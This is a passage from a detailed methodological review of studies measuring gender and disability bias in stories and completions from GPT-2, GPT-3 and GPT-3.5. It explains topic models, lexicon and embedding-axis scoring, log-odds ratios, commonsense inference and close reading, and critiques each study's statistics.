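Lucy and Bamman tested how well a prompt can steer a story away from stereotypes, for example by introducing a heroine in parliament. They applied their topic model to the prompts, selected those in which a gendered topic such as family or politics had a share above 0.15, and measured how much of that topic the stories contained.

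When the prompt was about family, stories stayed on the subject or expanded on it more if the main character was feminine. When the prompt was about politics, they stayed political more if the character was masculine. A prompt that goes against the stereotype therefore has some effect, but it tends to fade sooner. Lucy and Bamman show this in a chart but don't state the size of the difference. The politics result is again more convincing, because words like "girl" and "mom" would help keep the family topic's share high in any story about a heroine.

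They chose the threshold of 0.15 by looking at prompts, and noted that those above it tended to contain at least one word related to the topic. What it takes to pass depends on the length of the sentence. According to R Documentation's *MalletLDA*, a manual page for the same software, the program by default adds five imaginary words to every text and divides them evenly among the topics. With 50 topics, each gets a tenth of a word. If $k$ of the $n$ words that the model counts in a prompt belong to family, the topic's share is roughly

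$$\frac{k + 0.1}{n + 5}$$

In a prompt with eight such words, one family word gives a share of 0.08 and two give 0.16, so a prompt needs two to pass. In a prompt with only two such words, one family word is enough. If Lucy and Bamman's version had the same defaults, some of their "family" prompts may have mentioned family only once, with a word such as "sister". Repeating the test at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would show whether the result depends on the cut-off.

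The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the finding as limited success for "explicitly designed prompts" against stereotypes. This overstates what was tested, because the prompts were sentences from novels that happened to mention family or politics and were not written to counter stereotypes. A prompt that told the model to keep the heroine in parliament throughout the story might have done much better.

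## Measuring appearance, intellect and power in the words used for characters

Lucy and Bamman also scored the words attached to each main character for appearance, intellect and power, because a topic model describes a whole story and can't show how the text portrays its main character. For example, GPT-3 could write a story about politics in which the heroine is a timid member of parliament. They chose these three traits because earlier research had found that fiction often portrays men as strong, intelligent leaders, and portrays women as weak while focusing on their looks.

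### Finding the words that describe a character

The researchers collected the words with a parser, a program that identifies the subject of each verb and the noun each adjective describes. They kept the verbs and adjectives that had the main character as their subject, and any adjectives attached directly to the character's name. For example, "Young Douloti was afraid, and she ran" gives "young", "afraid" and "ran". They linked feminine characters only to feminine pronouns, and masculine characters only to masculine ones. They left out the words of the prompt because a novelist wrote those.

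This method misses a lot of description. In "Her eyes were beautiful", the adjective belongs to "eyes", and in "She was a beautiful woman", it belongs to "woman", so neither would count. In "He rescued her", the verb counts only for him. The rule is the same for both genders, but if GPT-3 describes women's faces and bodies in more detail than men's, the appearance score will understate the gap between them.

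### Where the word lists came from

Lucy and Bamman compared these words with four lexicons, each a list of words chosen to represent an idea. Three came from *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016), a study of gender stereotypes in 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad. Fast and colleagues took categories such as "dominant" and "submissive" from earlier research on stereotypes, then paid online workers to judge how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives on Wattpad related to each category. They added a word to a category's list if at least two of three workers rated it as related or strongly related.

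The intellect lexicon came from *Empath* (Fast, Chen and Bernstein, 2016), which describes a tool for building word lists. The tool starts with a few seed words and finds other words that Wattpad authors use in similar contexts. Online workers then remove the words that don't fit, and a word stays if two of three workers think it is at least weakly related.

| Lexicon | Words | Categories combined | Examples |
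|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 201 | beautiful, sexual | attractive, cute, hot |
| Intellect | 98 | Empath categories that include "intellectual" | intellectual |
| Strength | 113 | strong, dominant | intimidating, smash, command |
| Weakness | 141 | weak, dependent, submissive, afraid | fragile, clingy, whimper |

Lucy and Bamman scored every verb and adjective by its similarity to the words in a lexicon. They did not count how often the listed words describe women and men, because a very common word, such as "want", can dominate a count, and a count ignores related words that are not on the list. The Wattpad lists, which cover only the 2,000 most common words, are especially likely to miss rarer ones. Similarity scores are harder to check than counts, which let a reader see which words produced a gap. Even a verb like "said" gets a power score, although it has little to do with power.

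### Measuring how similar two words are

The comparison uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings, so "whimper" and "sob" would get similar numbers. Lucy and Bamman trained embeddings of 100 numbers per word on the GPT-3 stories and the books using word2vec, a method that learns the numbers by predicting which words occur near one another.

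The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each pair of matching numbers in the two lists. Treating the lists as arrows and dividing by both arrows' lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the embeddings that Empath uses, the closest word to "depressed" is "sad", at 0.75, followed by "heartbroken" at 0.74.

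A word's appearance score is its average similarity to the 201 words in the appearance lexicon, and its intellect score is its average similarity to the 98 words in the intellect lexicon.

### Why power needs an axis between opposites

Average similarity measures power poorly because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" tend to have similar embeddings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The two adjectives fit the same sentences, so a method that learns from context places them close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) proposes adjusting the finished embeddings to move known opposites apart.

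Lucy and Bamman instead used a method from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*. It averages the embeddings of the strong words, averages those of the weak words, and subtracts the second average from the first. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving a direction that runs from weakness to strength. A word's score is its cosine similarity to that direction:

$$S(x) = \cos\left(x,\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} a - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} b\right)$$

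Here $x$ is the word's embedding, $A$ is the strength lexicon and $B$ is the weakness lexicon. The score is positive for words that lean towards strength and negative for words that lean towards weakness.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the strong words averaged (0.8, 0.2) and that the weak words averaged (0.2, 0.6). The axis is then (0.6, −0.4). If "command" is (0.9, 0.1), its score is

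$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-0.4)}{\sqrt{0.82}\,\sqrt{0.52}} = \frac{0.50}{0.653} \approx 0.77$$

If "tremble" is (0.1, 0.7), the same calculation gives about −0.43. Comparing "tremble" with only the strong words would give a similarity of 0.38, so a character who trembled would look mildly strong.

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, tested both methods against human ratings of English words. For dominance, a quality close to power, average similarity correlated with the ratings at only 0.34, compared with 0.76 for an axis. The axis also matched the ratings much better for how positive and how active a word is.

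This supports the power score but calls for caution about the appearance and intellect scores, which use average similarity. The problem is mild for appearance. Words like "ugly" probably score high because they appear in the same contexts as "beautiful", so the score measures attention to looks rather than attractiveness. The problem is more serious for intellect, because a character whom GPT-3 repeatedly describes as stupid could score as highly intellectual.

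### Standardising the scores

The three raw scores are on different scales, so Lucy and Bamman converted them to z-scores by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. If the average power score were 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.24, "command" would become 3 and "tremble" −2. A heroine who commanded once and trembled three times would average −0.75. Lucy and Bamman then averaged the scores of all the words attached to characters of each gender.

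Zero on this scale is the average for the collection, so even if every character were timid, those less timid than average would have positive power scores. The results can therefore show that GPT-3 portrayed women as less powerful than men, but not that it portrayed women as weak.

### What the scores showed

Feminine characters scored higher than masculine ones on appearance and lower on power, both in GPT-3's stories and in the book excerpts. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and also held in the matched stories, which had identical openings.

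Feminine characters usually had the highest intellect scores, contrary to the stereotype of the clever man, but the difference was not significant in the matched stories. Lucy and Bamman suggest that intellect may depend more on other content than on gender. These results are weak evidence that GPT-3 portrayed women as more intelligent, because of how the score treats opposites and because a separate study of "brilliant" characters reached a different result.

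Characters in the books scored somewhat higher on power and intellect than GPT-3's characters. The gaps between the genders were similar in both sets of texts, with women scoring lower.

Lucy and Bamman plotted the gaps without stating their sizes, and in a collection this large even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. Huang and colleagues give a better idea of how large the gaps are. They applied similar measures to 206,226 stories by GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, and to 272,600 stories that Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. The table shows the average score for female protagonists minus the average for male ones, in standard deviations.

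| | Reddit users | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |

These gaps are small compared with the differences between individual stories. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 story about a man would have a higher power score than one about a woman only about 55% of the time. A reader would be unlikely to notice the gap in one story, though it could matter across thousands. The power gap in GPT-3.5's stories is about twice the gap in the human-written stories, but Huang and colleagues did not match male and female protagonists by prompt, so part of either gap could come from the prompts.

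The results for GPT-3.5 agree with Lucy and Bamman's on appearance and power but not on intellect, where women scored slightly lower.

### Trying to make characters stronger with verbs

Lucy and Bamman also tested whether the verb in a prompt could change how GPT-3 described the character. They selected prompts in which the character was the subject of a thinking verb, such as "summarize", "interpret" or "critique", and prompts in which the character was the subject of a verb that implies power over someone else. The thinking verbs came from Bloom's Taxonomy, which teachers use to assess learning.

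When prompts contained thinking verbs, GPT-3 described characters in words with higher intellect scores. Lucy and Bamman excluded the prompt's own words from the scores, so the thinking verbs themselves did not contribute to this rise. High-power verbs produced no similar rise in power scores. Even when the prompt contained a high-power verb, non-masculine characters (feminine characters and those with neither label) had lower average power scores than masculine characters did across all prompts.

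Lucy and Bamman concluded that the traditional difference in power may be hard to override and may require more targeted prompts. Their test is too weak to show how hard, mainly because of the verb list. The list came from *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), in which online workers read 1,700 verbs in sentences like "X rescued Y" and judged whether X or Y had more power. The workers gave X more power for 72.8% of the verbs. If Lucy and Bamman counted all of those as high-power verbs, many of the prompts they selected may have been quite ordinary. The workers' agreement was also modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they rarely gave the same verb opposite labels.

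The power score also measures something different from the verb list. Sap and colleagues asked who had more power in a single action, while the power score contrasts strong and dominant characters with weak, dependent, submissive and frightened ones. A girl who rescues her brother has power in the first sense, but the rest of the story might still describe her as frightened, which would lower her power score. One verb in an opening sentence may also have little effect on a thousand-word story.

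Lucy and Bamman compared prompts that contained certain verbs with the full set of prompts, rather than swapping verbs within a sentence. The novels that supplied those prompts may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a character who critiques something may well come from a novel about academics, and that setting could raise the intellect score regardless of the verb. They could have isolated the verb's effect by giving the model both "Douloti obeyed the officer" and "Douloti commanded the officer", and repeating this with many names and verbs.

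### How much depends on the choice of words

All of these scores depend on word lists that somebody chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited studies of bias and found that researchers often reused them without testing them on the new texts. Some lists contained the stereotypes they were supposed to detect. Empath's list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a text will seem to link women with housework whenever it mentions a mother. Its list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Lucy and Bamman's intellect lexicon also came from Empath, though they used neither of these two lists.

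Antoniak and Mimno also showed that using a different word list can change a study's conclusion. They took six lists of words for women from earlier studies and used embeddings trained on book reviews to measure how similar each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results for reviews of romances but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography, so the choice of list affected which genre seemed to portray women more negatively. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the analysis from its description and reproduced most of the results.

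An axis between opposites is sensitive to word choice too. An and colleagues tested how well such axes separate positive words from negative ones. The axis from "bad" to "good" gave a randomly chosen positive word a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one 92.4% of the time, but the axis from "evil" to "happy" did so only 67.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Axes built from the most extreme words in two ready-made sentiment lexicons gave 77.8% and 67.5%. Lucy and Bamman also used ready-made lists for strength and weakness, although these at least came from fiction, and they did not report checking the resulting axis against human judgments.

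*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) argues more broadly that researchers have no agreed standard for the evidence a bias measure needs before anyone should trust it. Repeating the analysis of the GPT-3 stories with other word lists would be a useful check. Lucy and Bamman's published materials include the extracted adjectives and verbs, so other researchers can do this without access to the model.

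Some evidence suggests that the power result doesn't depend on one list. Huang and colleagues also measured dominance, using an axis built from human ratings of about 20,000 English words instead of the Wattpad lists. Female protagonists again scored lower, although the gap in GPT-3.5's stories was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for power.

The choice between counting words and measuring their similarity may matter more for appearance. When Fast and colleagues counted words on Wattpad, their "beautiful" category was 1.06 times as common for male characters as for female ones, and "sexual" was 1.22 times as common. Lucy and Bamman combined these two categories to measure appearance. The word "beautiful" was 3.3 times as common for women, but "dreamy", "hot" and "cute" were more common for men. Because the appearance lexicon includes words used more for men, the higher scores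 of GPT-3's female characters are more informative. But nobody knows whether a plain count of GPT-3's words would show the same gap.

### Embeddings trained on gendered stories

Lucy and Bamman trained their embeddings on the same stories and books whose bias they wanted to measure. The embeddings therefore reflect how words are used in fiction, which is an advantage, but the method is partly circular. On Wattpad, "fragile" described female characters about six times as often as male ones, and "intimidating" described male characters about twice as often as female ones. If GPT-3's stories and the books have a similar pattern, words for weakness will often occur near "she" and words for strength near "he". Embeddings are built from neighbouring words, so the axis from weakness to strength will also run partly from "she" to "he".

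A verb unrelated to power can then get a power score from its gender associations alone. Suppose that the embeddings in the earlier example had a third number, which recorded only whether a word tends to occur near "he" or near "she". If the strong words averaged 0.3 on it and the weak words −0.3, the axis would be (0.6, −0.4, 0.6). A verb with the numbers (0.4, 0.6) would score zero on the original axis. If it occurred a little more often near "he", giving it a third number of 0.2, its score would rise to 0.17. If it occurred a little more often near "she", giving it a third number of −0.2, its score would fall to −0.17. Men would appear more powerful for doing things that men in these stories usually do, even if those things involve no power.

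Matched stories don't remove the circularity, because Lucy and Bamman scored them with the same kind of embeddings. One solution would be to replace every name and pronoun with a neutral marker before training the embeddings. Another is to use embeddings trained on other texts. Huang and colleagues did this and still found lower power scores for female protagonists, so the circularity probably didn't produce the whole gap. However, other texts also associate words with gender.

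Studies that counted words in human fiction, without using embeddings, also found that male characters were portrayed as more powerful. Fast and colleagues found that on Wattpad, words for strength were about twice as common for male characters, and words for weakness were 1.73 times as common for female ones. In 772 film scripts, Sap and colleagues found that men were more often the subjects of verbs that gave them power over someone else. Neither study tested GPT-3, but both make it more plausible that the model learned a real pattern in fiction and that the gap is not just a product of the embeddings.

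Even a perfect word list would miss part of what makes a character powerful. A heroine who frightens her enemies may get a lower power score, because "frighten" probably occurs in the same contexts as words for being afraid. Fast and colleagues give the example of an independent woman who dies after leading a rebellion. Her death means something different from the death of a submissive beauty, but a method that scores one word at a time gives "die" the same score in both stories.

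## Other ways the early stories were analysed

Lucy and Bamman chose in advance which qualities to score, so their word lists could not reveal stereotypes about other qualities. Other researchers compared all the words a model used for women and men, used software to infer what a story implied, or read the text closely. Two of the four main studies analysed short completions that were not really stories, and one used GPT-2 instead of GPT-3.

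### Finding the words that set two groups apart

*Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the models associate brilliance with men. The researchers generated 3,200 stories with davinci and 3,200 with InstructGPT. Each prompt described the main character as brilliant, super smart, a genius or a brainiac, and half the characters were women. They then looked for verbs and adjectives used more for one gender than for the other.

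Simple comparisons of how often two groups use each word can be misleading, as Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed in *Fightin' Words* using US Senate speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, "to" became the most Democratic word and "the" one of the most Republican, because very common words produce the largest differences by chance. When they used ratios instead, rare words had the most extreme scores, and "bankruptcy" came out as strongly Democratic. They solved this by adjusting each ratio for how much evidence there was.

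Applied to gender, the method starts with $y_M$, the number of times a word describes men, and $n_M$, the number of all words describing men. $y_F$ and $n_F$ are the same counts for women. The score, called a log-odds ratio, is

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_M + \alpha}{n_M + \alpha_0 - y_M - \alpha} - \log\frac{y_F + \alpha}{n_F + \alpha_0 - y_F - \alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number of imaginary extra uses of the word, added to both groups in proportion to how common the word is overall, and $\alpha_0$ is the total for all words. These additions are known as a Dirichlet prior. They pull the score towards zero, so a word needs a fair amount of real data to get a high one. The last step is to divide by the approximate standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance:

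$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_M+\alpha} + \dfrac{1}{y_F+\alpha}}}$$

Suppose that a set of stories has 10,000 descriptive words for each gender, and that "invented" describes men 30 times and women 10 times. "Invented" makes up 0.2% of all the words, so $\alpha$ is 2 if $\alpha_0$ is 1,000. The log-odds ratio is then 0.98, the standard error is 0.34, and $z$ is 2.9. If "tinkered" describes men three times and women once, its log-odds ratio is also 0.98, but its $z$ is only 0.9. By the usual standard, a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance, so only the result for "invented" is significant, although both words are about three times as common for men.

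### Brilliant women and brilliant men

In InstructGPT's stories, the 15 words most associated with men included "created", "invented", "tinkering" and "developed". The closest equivalent for women was "invents", which ranked 21st. The top 30 for women also included "learning", "graduated" and "striving". In davinci's stories, the top 30 included "won" and "wins" for men, and "loves", "cares" and "wears" for women.

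Shihadeh and colleagues also report scores for individual words, but many of these are weak evidence. The table shows some of the scores for InstructGPT.

| Word | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|
| decided | 4.273 | 0.055 |
| smarter | 1.335 | −0.873 |
| successful | 0.312 | −0.818 |
| brilliant | 0.167 | −0.905 |
| mistaken | −0.891 | 0.887 |
| smartest | −6.216 | −5.976 |

The paper calls these scores log-odds ratios, but they are almost certainly $z$ values. The highest score for men in davinci's stories is 6.411, which as a log-odds ratio would make the odds of the word about 600 times as high for men. If the scores are $z$ values, "decided" is the only word in the table clearly associated with either gender. The scores for "brilliant", which the researchers cite as evidence of bias, are well within the range expected by chance. Even some of the top 30 words for men in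 davinci's stories, such as "developed" at 1.341, fall below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The invention words near the top of InstructGPT's list are much better evidence of bias.

The men's and women's scores are also not equal and opposite, as they would be if the researchers had compared men directly with women. Their software sorted people into several groups, including a catch-all for words such as "farmer", and apparently compared each group with the others. "Smartest" scores far below zero for both genders, so it is probably associated with one of the other groups. Shihadeh and colleagues nevertheless took the men's negative score to mean that the word is associated more with women. They published their data, so other researchers could compare men and women directly.

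Shihadeh and colleagues also used six ready-made lexicons. Both models gave women less power, agency and dominance, where agency means control over one's own life and dominance means influence. Both also gave women higher sentiment scores, which the researchers interpret as a sign of the writer's warmer attitude. Yet men scored higher on valence, which measures how pleasant the words are. These results are compatible because the sentiment scores came from verbs and the valence scores from adjectives, so InstructGPT was more positive about women only in its verbs.

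Two of InstructGPT's stories show how warmth and low power can go together, with a female genius who is more likeable than the male genius but lacks his achievements. The woman is beautiful, has many suitors and meets her true love. The man solves every problem and invents things that make people's lives easier, but he is arrogant.

These results seem to conflict with Lucy and Bamman's weak evidence that GPT-3 portrayed women as more intelligent, partly because the two teams measured different things. "Learning" and "graduated" probably score high on Lucy and Bamman's intellect measure, but Shihadeh and colleagues count them as signs of effort, in contrast to the men's inventions. A model that writes about studious women and inventive men could produce both results.

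The prompts also differed. Most of Lucy and Bamman's had nothing to do with intelligence, whereas every prompt in the brilliance study described the character as exceptionally clever. The brilliance study therefore shows how the models portray a character they are told is a genius, but provides little evidence of how often they would make a woman clever without being told to.

One advantage of these prompts over Lucy and Bamman's is that they fixed the character's gender before the plot began. For davinci, Shihadeh and colleagues used 20 names in openings such as "Chloe is a genius". They left out names whose gender the model often switched. Lucy and Bamman's matched stories favour those names, so the lower power of female characters appears with both kinds of name. To keep the names' other associations from distorting the comparison, Shihadeh and colleagues chose women's and men's names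 from the same five age groups, and in each group took the names that people in an earlier survey had rated most and least competent.

### What a story implies without stating it

A list of the words attached to a character can miss a stereotype that lies in what the character does. Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, give the example of a story in which women cry, which implies that they are emotionally weak without using the word "weak". (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied GPT-3.5.)

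They generated the stories with GPT-2, which they had trained further on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 very short stories by people. The results are therefore not evidence about GPT-3, and some of the bias may come from ROCStories. The model was given titles and wrote 9,796 stories, which averaged only 37 tokens.

In one example, Tina makes spaghetti for her boyfriend, who eats it all and says it is good. When Tina tries it, she finds it disgusting and is touched that he pretended. The analysis went through these steps:

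1. A program found all the mentions of each character and took the most frequently mentioned one, Tina, as the protagonist.
2. The pronouns "she" and "her" marked the story as female.
3. The program replaced Tina with "Protagonist" and her boyfriend with "CharacterA", which removed most of the direct clues to gender.
4. COMeT, a model trained to make commonsense guesses about everyday events, read the sentences and guessed the protagonist's qualities, feelings and motives. From the first sentence it guessed that she was friendly, that she wanted to feed someone and that the other person would be grateful.
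5. The researchers scored these guesses with word lists, including the ones Lucy and Bamman had used for appearance and intellect.

The word "friendly" never appears in the story, so a method that scores only the story's own words would miss it. COMeT also had no information about Tina's gender, so it could not label her friendly simply because she was a woman.

COMeT's inferences about male protagonists related more to intellect, and those about female protagonists more to appearance. The same was true of the human-written stories, but the appearance gap was larger in GPT-2's. Women's motives more often concerned family, the body and sex, and men's more often money, power, leisure, risk and death. Gender was linked to risk, death and anxiety only in GPT-2's stories. Overall, male and female protagonists' own feelings were about equally pleasant, but female protagonists were more likely to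 make other people feel good, as Tina does.

The method also adds a new source of error. COMeT inferred that Tina was hungry, which is plausible for someone making spaghetti but unsupported by a sentence about cooking for someone else. If COMeT has learned that people who shop for clothes want to be beautiful, it will add a concern with looks to every story about clothes shopping. Stories about women will then get more of these additions if GPT-2 writes about women shopping more often. Huang, Brahman and colleagues acknowledge that COMeT may introduce its own gender bias.

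The researchers trained two classifiers to guess the protagonist's gender. A simple one, trained on the words in the anonymised sentences, was right 57% of the time, which they took to mean that the sentences contained few obvious clues. A more powerful one, trained on COMeT's guesses about whole stories, was right 68.15% of the time, which they took as proof of substantial implicit bias.

The second result, 68% accuracy using COMeT's guesses, may be less than five percentage points better than always answering "male". GPT-2 wrote 3,619 stories with a male protagonist and 2,078 with a female one. The rest, mostly told in the first person, had no clear gender. If the test stories had the same mix, always answering "male" would have been right 63.5% of the time, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers balanced the test set. The two classifiers also differed in power and in how much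 text they saw, so the rise from 57% to 68% does not show how much COMeT contributed. Training the same classifier once on the anonymised stories and once on COMeT's guesses would show this.

### Reading completions closely

Palacios Barea, Boeren and Ferreira Goncalves (2023), in *At the intersection of humanity and technology*, used critical discourse analysis rather than scores. In this method, researchers read texts closely to see how the wording supports unequal power between groups. They looked at the associations words carry, what a text leaves out, groups set up as opposites, and the use of several near-synonyms to stress a point.

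The researchers wrote 56 prompts from a few templates, such as "Some people are more intelligent than others. For example, women are…". The topics were physical attributes, jobs, chores, intellect and feelings. A quarter of the prompts compared women with men, a quarter compared white people with people of colour, and half combined gender and race. The researchers ran each prompt once, at a temperature of 0.5, and read the completions in full.

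Close reading revealed details that a word score would probably miss. When the model wrote about how attractive people of colour are, it repeatedly called them "exotic". A sentiment classifier would probably rate that as praise, but Palacios Barea and colleagues point out that the word implies that white people are the norm. They also noticed that the model supported some claims about intelligence but not others. It cited supposed research on IQ tests to support the claim that men are more intelligent, and it made false claims about more developed minds to support the same claim about white people. When it began by calling white women more intelligent than black women, it added that there was no scientific evidence for this.

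A reader can overlook evidence that doesn't fit their interpretation. In the completions about jobs, GPT-3 described women as housewives and men as breadwinners, and Palacios Barea and colleagues argue that the rest of the men's text gives men an air of authority. Part of that text describes men as heads of households who manage the finances, but almost the same sentence appears in the completion about women.

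Running each prompt once is a bigger problem because it hides the variation between completions without reducing it. Palacios Barea and colleagues did so to keep the material consistent. Suppose the model treats prompts about women and men alike, ranking one gender above the other in 30% of its completions for each. In any pair of prompts, there is a 21% chance that the completion about men contains a ranking and the one about women does not. The study had seven such pairs, so the chance of at least one misleading contrast is 81%.

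The templates also prompt the model to rank people, as Palacios Barea and colleagues acknowledge. "Some people are stronger than others" is close to a request to name a stronger group. The researchers also didn't compare the completions with human writing, so they had no basis for concluding that GPT-3 "significantly exacerbates existing social biases".

It is not certain which model they tested. They call it "DaVinci" and describe it as the most capable in the GPT-3 series, but several completions begin "There is no definitive answer to this question", which sounds more like InstructGPT answering a request than davinci continuing a text.

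The study therefore shows that a GPT-3 model could produce these stereotypes and describes in detail how it worded them, but it can't show how often they occur. Close reading would work well as a first step before counting. For example, after noticing the word "exotic", the researchers could have run the same prompts a thousand times for each group and counted how often the word appeared.

### Sexualised violence in text about women

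Wyer and Black (2025), in *Algorithmic bias*, analysed far more text than the other studies and came across a subject that those studies had not looked for. They gave three GPT-3 models 15 prompts, using five openings ("can", "cannot", "should", "should not" and "Why are … so") for each of men, women and people in general. They based the prompts on a UN Women campaign and research by Safiya Noble, both of which had used similar phrases to expose sexism in Google searches. They generated 2,000 completions of up to 100 tokens per prompt from each model, 90,000 in total.

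They found the topics with BERTopic, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups similar texts. Unlike Lucy and Bamman's topic model, BERTopic by default puts each text into at most one group, so its results are counts of texts.

For the prompts about women, the largest topic was rape and other sexualised violence, and the second largest was abortion. Together they made up 24% of the completions in the 15 most common topics, so sexualised violence alone made up between 12% and 24%. These percentages leave out completions that belonged to smaller topics or to none. For men, the two largest topics were God and superheroes, which together made up 56% of the top 15. Sexualised violence was not among the main topics for men or for people in general.

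A topic count doesn't show what the completions say about the violence. A completion that condemns rape may well be grouped with one that excuses it. Wyer and Black's randomly drawn examples include one that blames victims and plays down the harm. Reading a few hundred completions from the topic and counting how many do this would show how common it is.

The openings also affect the topics. For people in general, 58% of the completions in the top 15 topics were about rudeness, which is an obvious way to continue "Why are people so". Wyer and Black combined the five openings when they counted topics, so it is unclear whether sexualised violence came up after all of them or mainly after one or two. They also note that BERTopic can give different topics when run again on the same data.

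Even with these limits, the contrast between women and men is hard to dismiss, because both groups had the same openings. But it comes from statements about women in general, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 wrote sexualised violence into stories about female characters.

### What instruction training changed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be more helpful and less harmful than davinci, so one might expect it to be less biased too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to sample requests and ranked the responses of different models. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the written responses, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted GPT-3 to produce text that the second model rated highly. Of the sample requests, 45.6% were for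 newly written text, and an illustrative one is for a story about a bear who befriends a seal.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. It did not do significantly better on two bias tests. Winogender tests whom a model takes a pronoun to refer to, and CrowS-Pairs tests whether it prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped version. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the two sets of models had the same architecture and were given the same tests. But both tests use short texts, and Lum and colleagues found that such tests did not predict bias in stories. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* later reported that the prompt "Write a story" led to harmful stereotypes from a newer chat model more often than any other prompt tested, though the overall rate was below one in 1,000.

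The brilliance study used stories, but it can't isolate the effect of the training because the two models had different prompts. Davinci continued sentences such as "Chloe is a genius", while InstructGPT answered requests such as "Write a story about a woman who is a genius". The request explicitly specifies the character's gender and may lead the model to write a fairy tale, with suitors and true love. Shihadeh and colleagues found a larger power gap in InstructGPT's stories and a larger dominance gap in davinci's, but either difference could come from the prompts. Giving both models the same opening, such as "There was once a woman who was a genius", would have avoided this problem.

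Wyer and Black used the same prompts to test davinci in February 2021, an instruction-trained GPT-3 in January 2022 and a model they call GPT-3.5 in April 2022. Over the three tests, toxic text about women increased while toxic text about men decreased. With the last model, "Men cannot" led to 13% more positive completions than "Women cannot", and "Men should not" led to 12% more than "Women should not".

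This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that InstructGPT was less toxic. Ouyang and colleagues reported an overall figure for prompts that asked for respectful text, while Wyer and Black didn't ask for it. An overall figure can also fall while the figure for one group rises. If the toxic share of completions fell from 10% to 4% for men and for people in general but rose from 10% to 13% for women, the average of the three would fall from 10% to 7%.

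The rise in toxicity also does not prove that instruction training made the models more hostile to women. The three models may have differed in other ways, such as their training text, and an unfinished phrase like "Women can" is an odd prompt for a model trained to answer requests. The toxicity classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as abusive, so it may have rated text as toxic for mentioning sexual violence, even when the text condemned it. Wyer and Black did not break down their topics by model, so the rise in toxicity could reflect more text about violence, a more hostile tone, or both.

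## The GPT-3 test with deaf and blind people in the prompt

Al Amin and Kabir tested whether GPT-3 writes more negatively when the prompt mentions a deaf or blind person. On average, 64.5% of the text was positive when the prompt mentioned no disability, compared with 34.3% for a blind person and 29.2% for a deaf person. These gaps are large, but the test was preliminary and used fragments of at most 20 words rather than stories. The software that scored the text also tends to give a sentence a lower score just for containing "deaf" or "blind", so much of the gap may not come from GPT-3.

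### Fourteen prompts in three versions

The prompts came from a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for the name of a group. Each prompt was "The person" followed by one of 14 verbs, such as "teaches", "leads" or "feels". Two more versions added "deaf" or "blind" before "person". Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021) originally wrote the prompts in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* for BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words.

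The versions of the prompt differ by only one word, so the gap can't come from differences in the source sentences, as it could in the gender study. However, a prompt like "The person produces" gives the model no setting or plot, so its output is a poor guide to what it would write in a story.

Al Amin and Kabir generated 40 sets of text for each version at a temperature of 0.9. One classifier labelled each text positive or negative, and another gave it a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how abusive the text is. The paper also prints the sentiment labels for one sample text per prompt.

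| | "The person" | "The blind person" | "The deaf person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of positive text | 64.5% | 34.3% | 29.2% |
| Positive texts in the sample of 14 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean of the listed toxicity scores | close to 0 | 0.055 | 0.047 |

### Selecting texts against the hypothesis

Al Amin and Kabir tried to make their hypothesis harder to confirm. For prompts that didn't mention a disability, they chose a set with a higher share of negative text, and for prompts about deaf or blind people, they chose a set with a higher share of positive text. For toxicity, they chose the lowest-scoring text for each prompt. A gap that remains after this selection should be smaller than the typical gap, so it would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

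The published numbers don't fit this rule, though. In the sample, 14% of the texts about a blind person and 21% of those about a deaf person are positive. Both figures are below the averages of 34.3% and 29.2%, although the selection should have put them above those averages.

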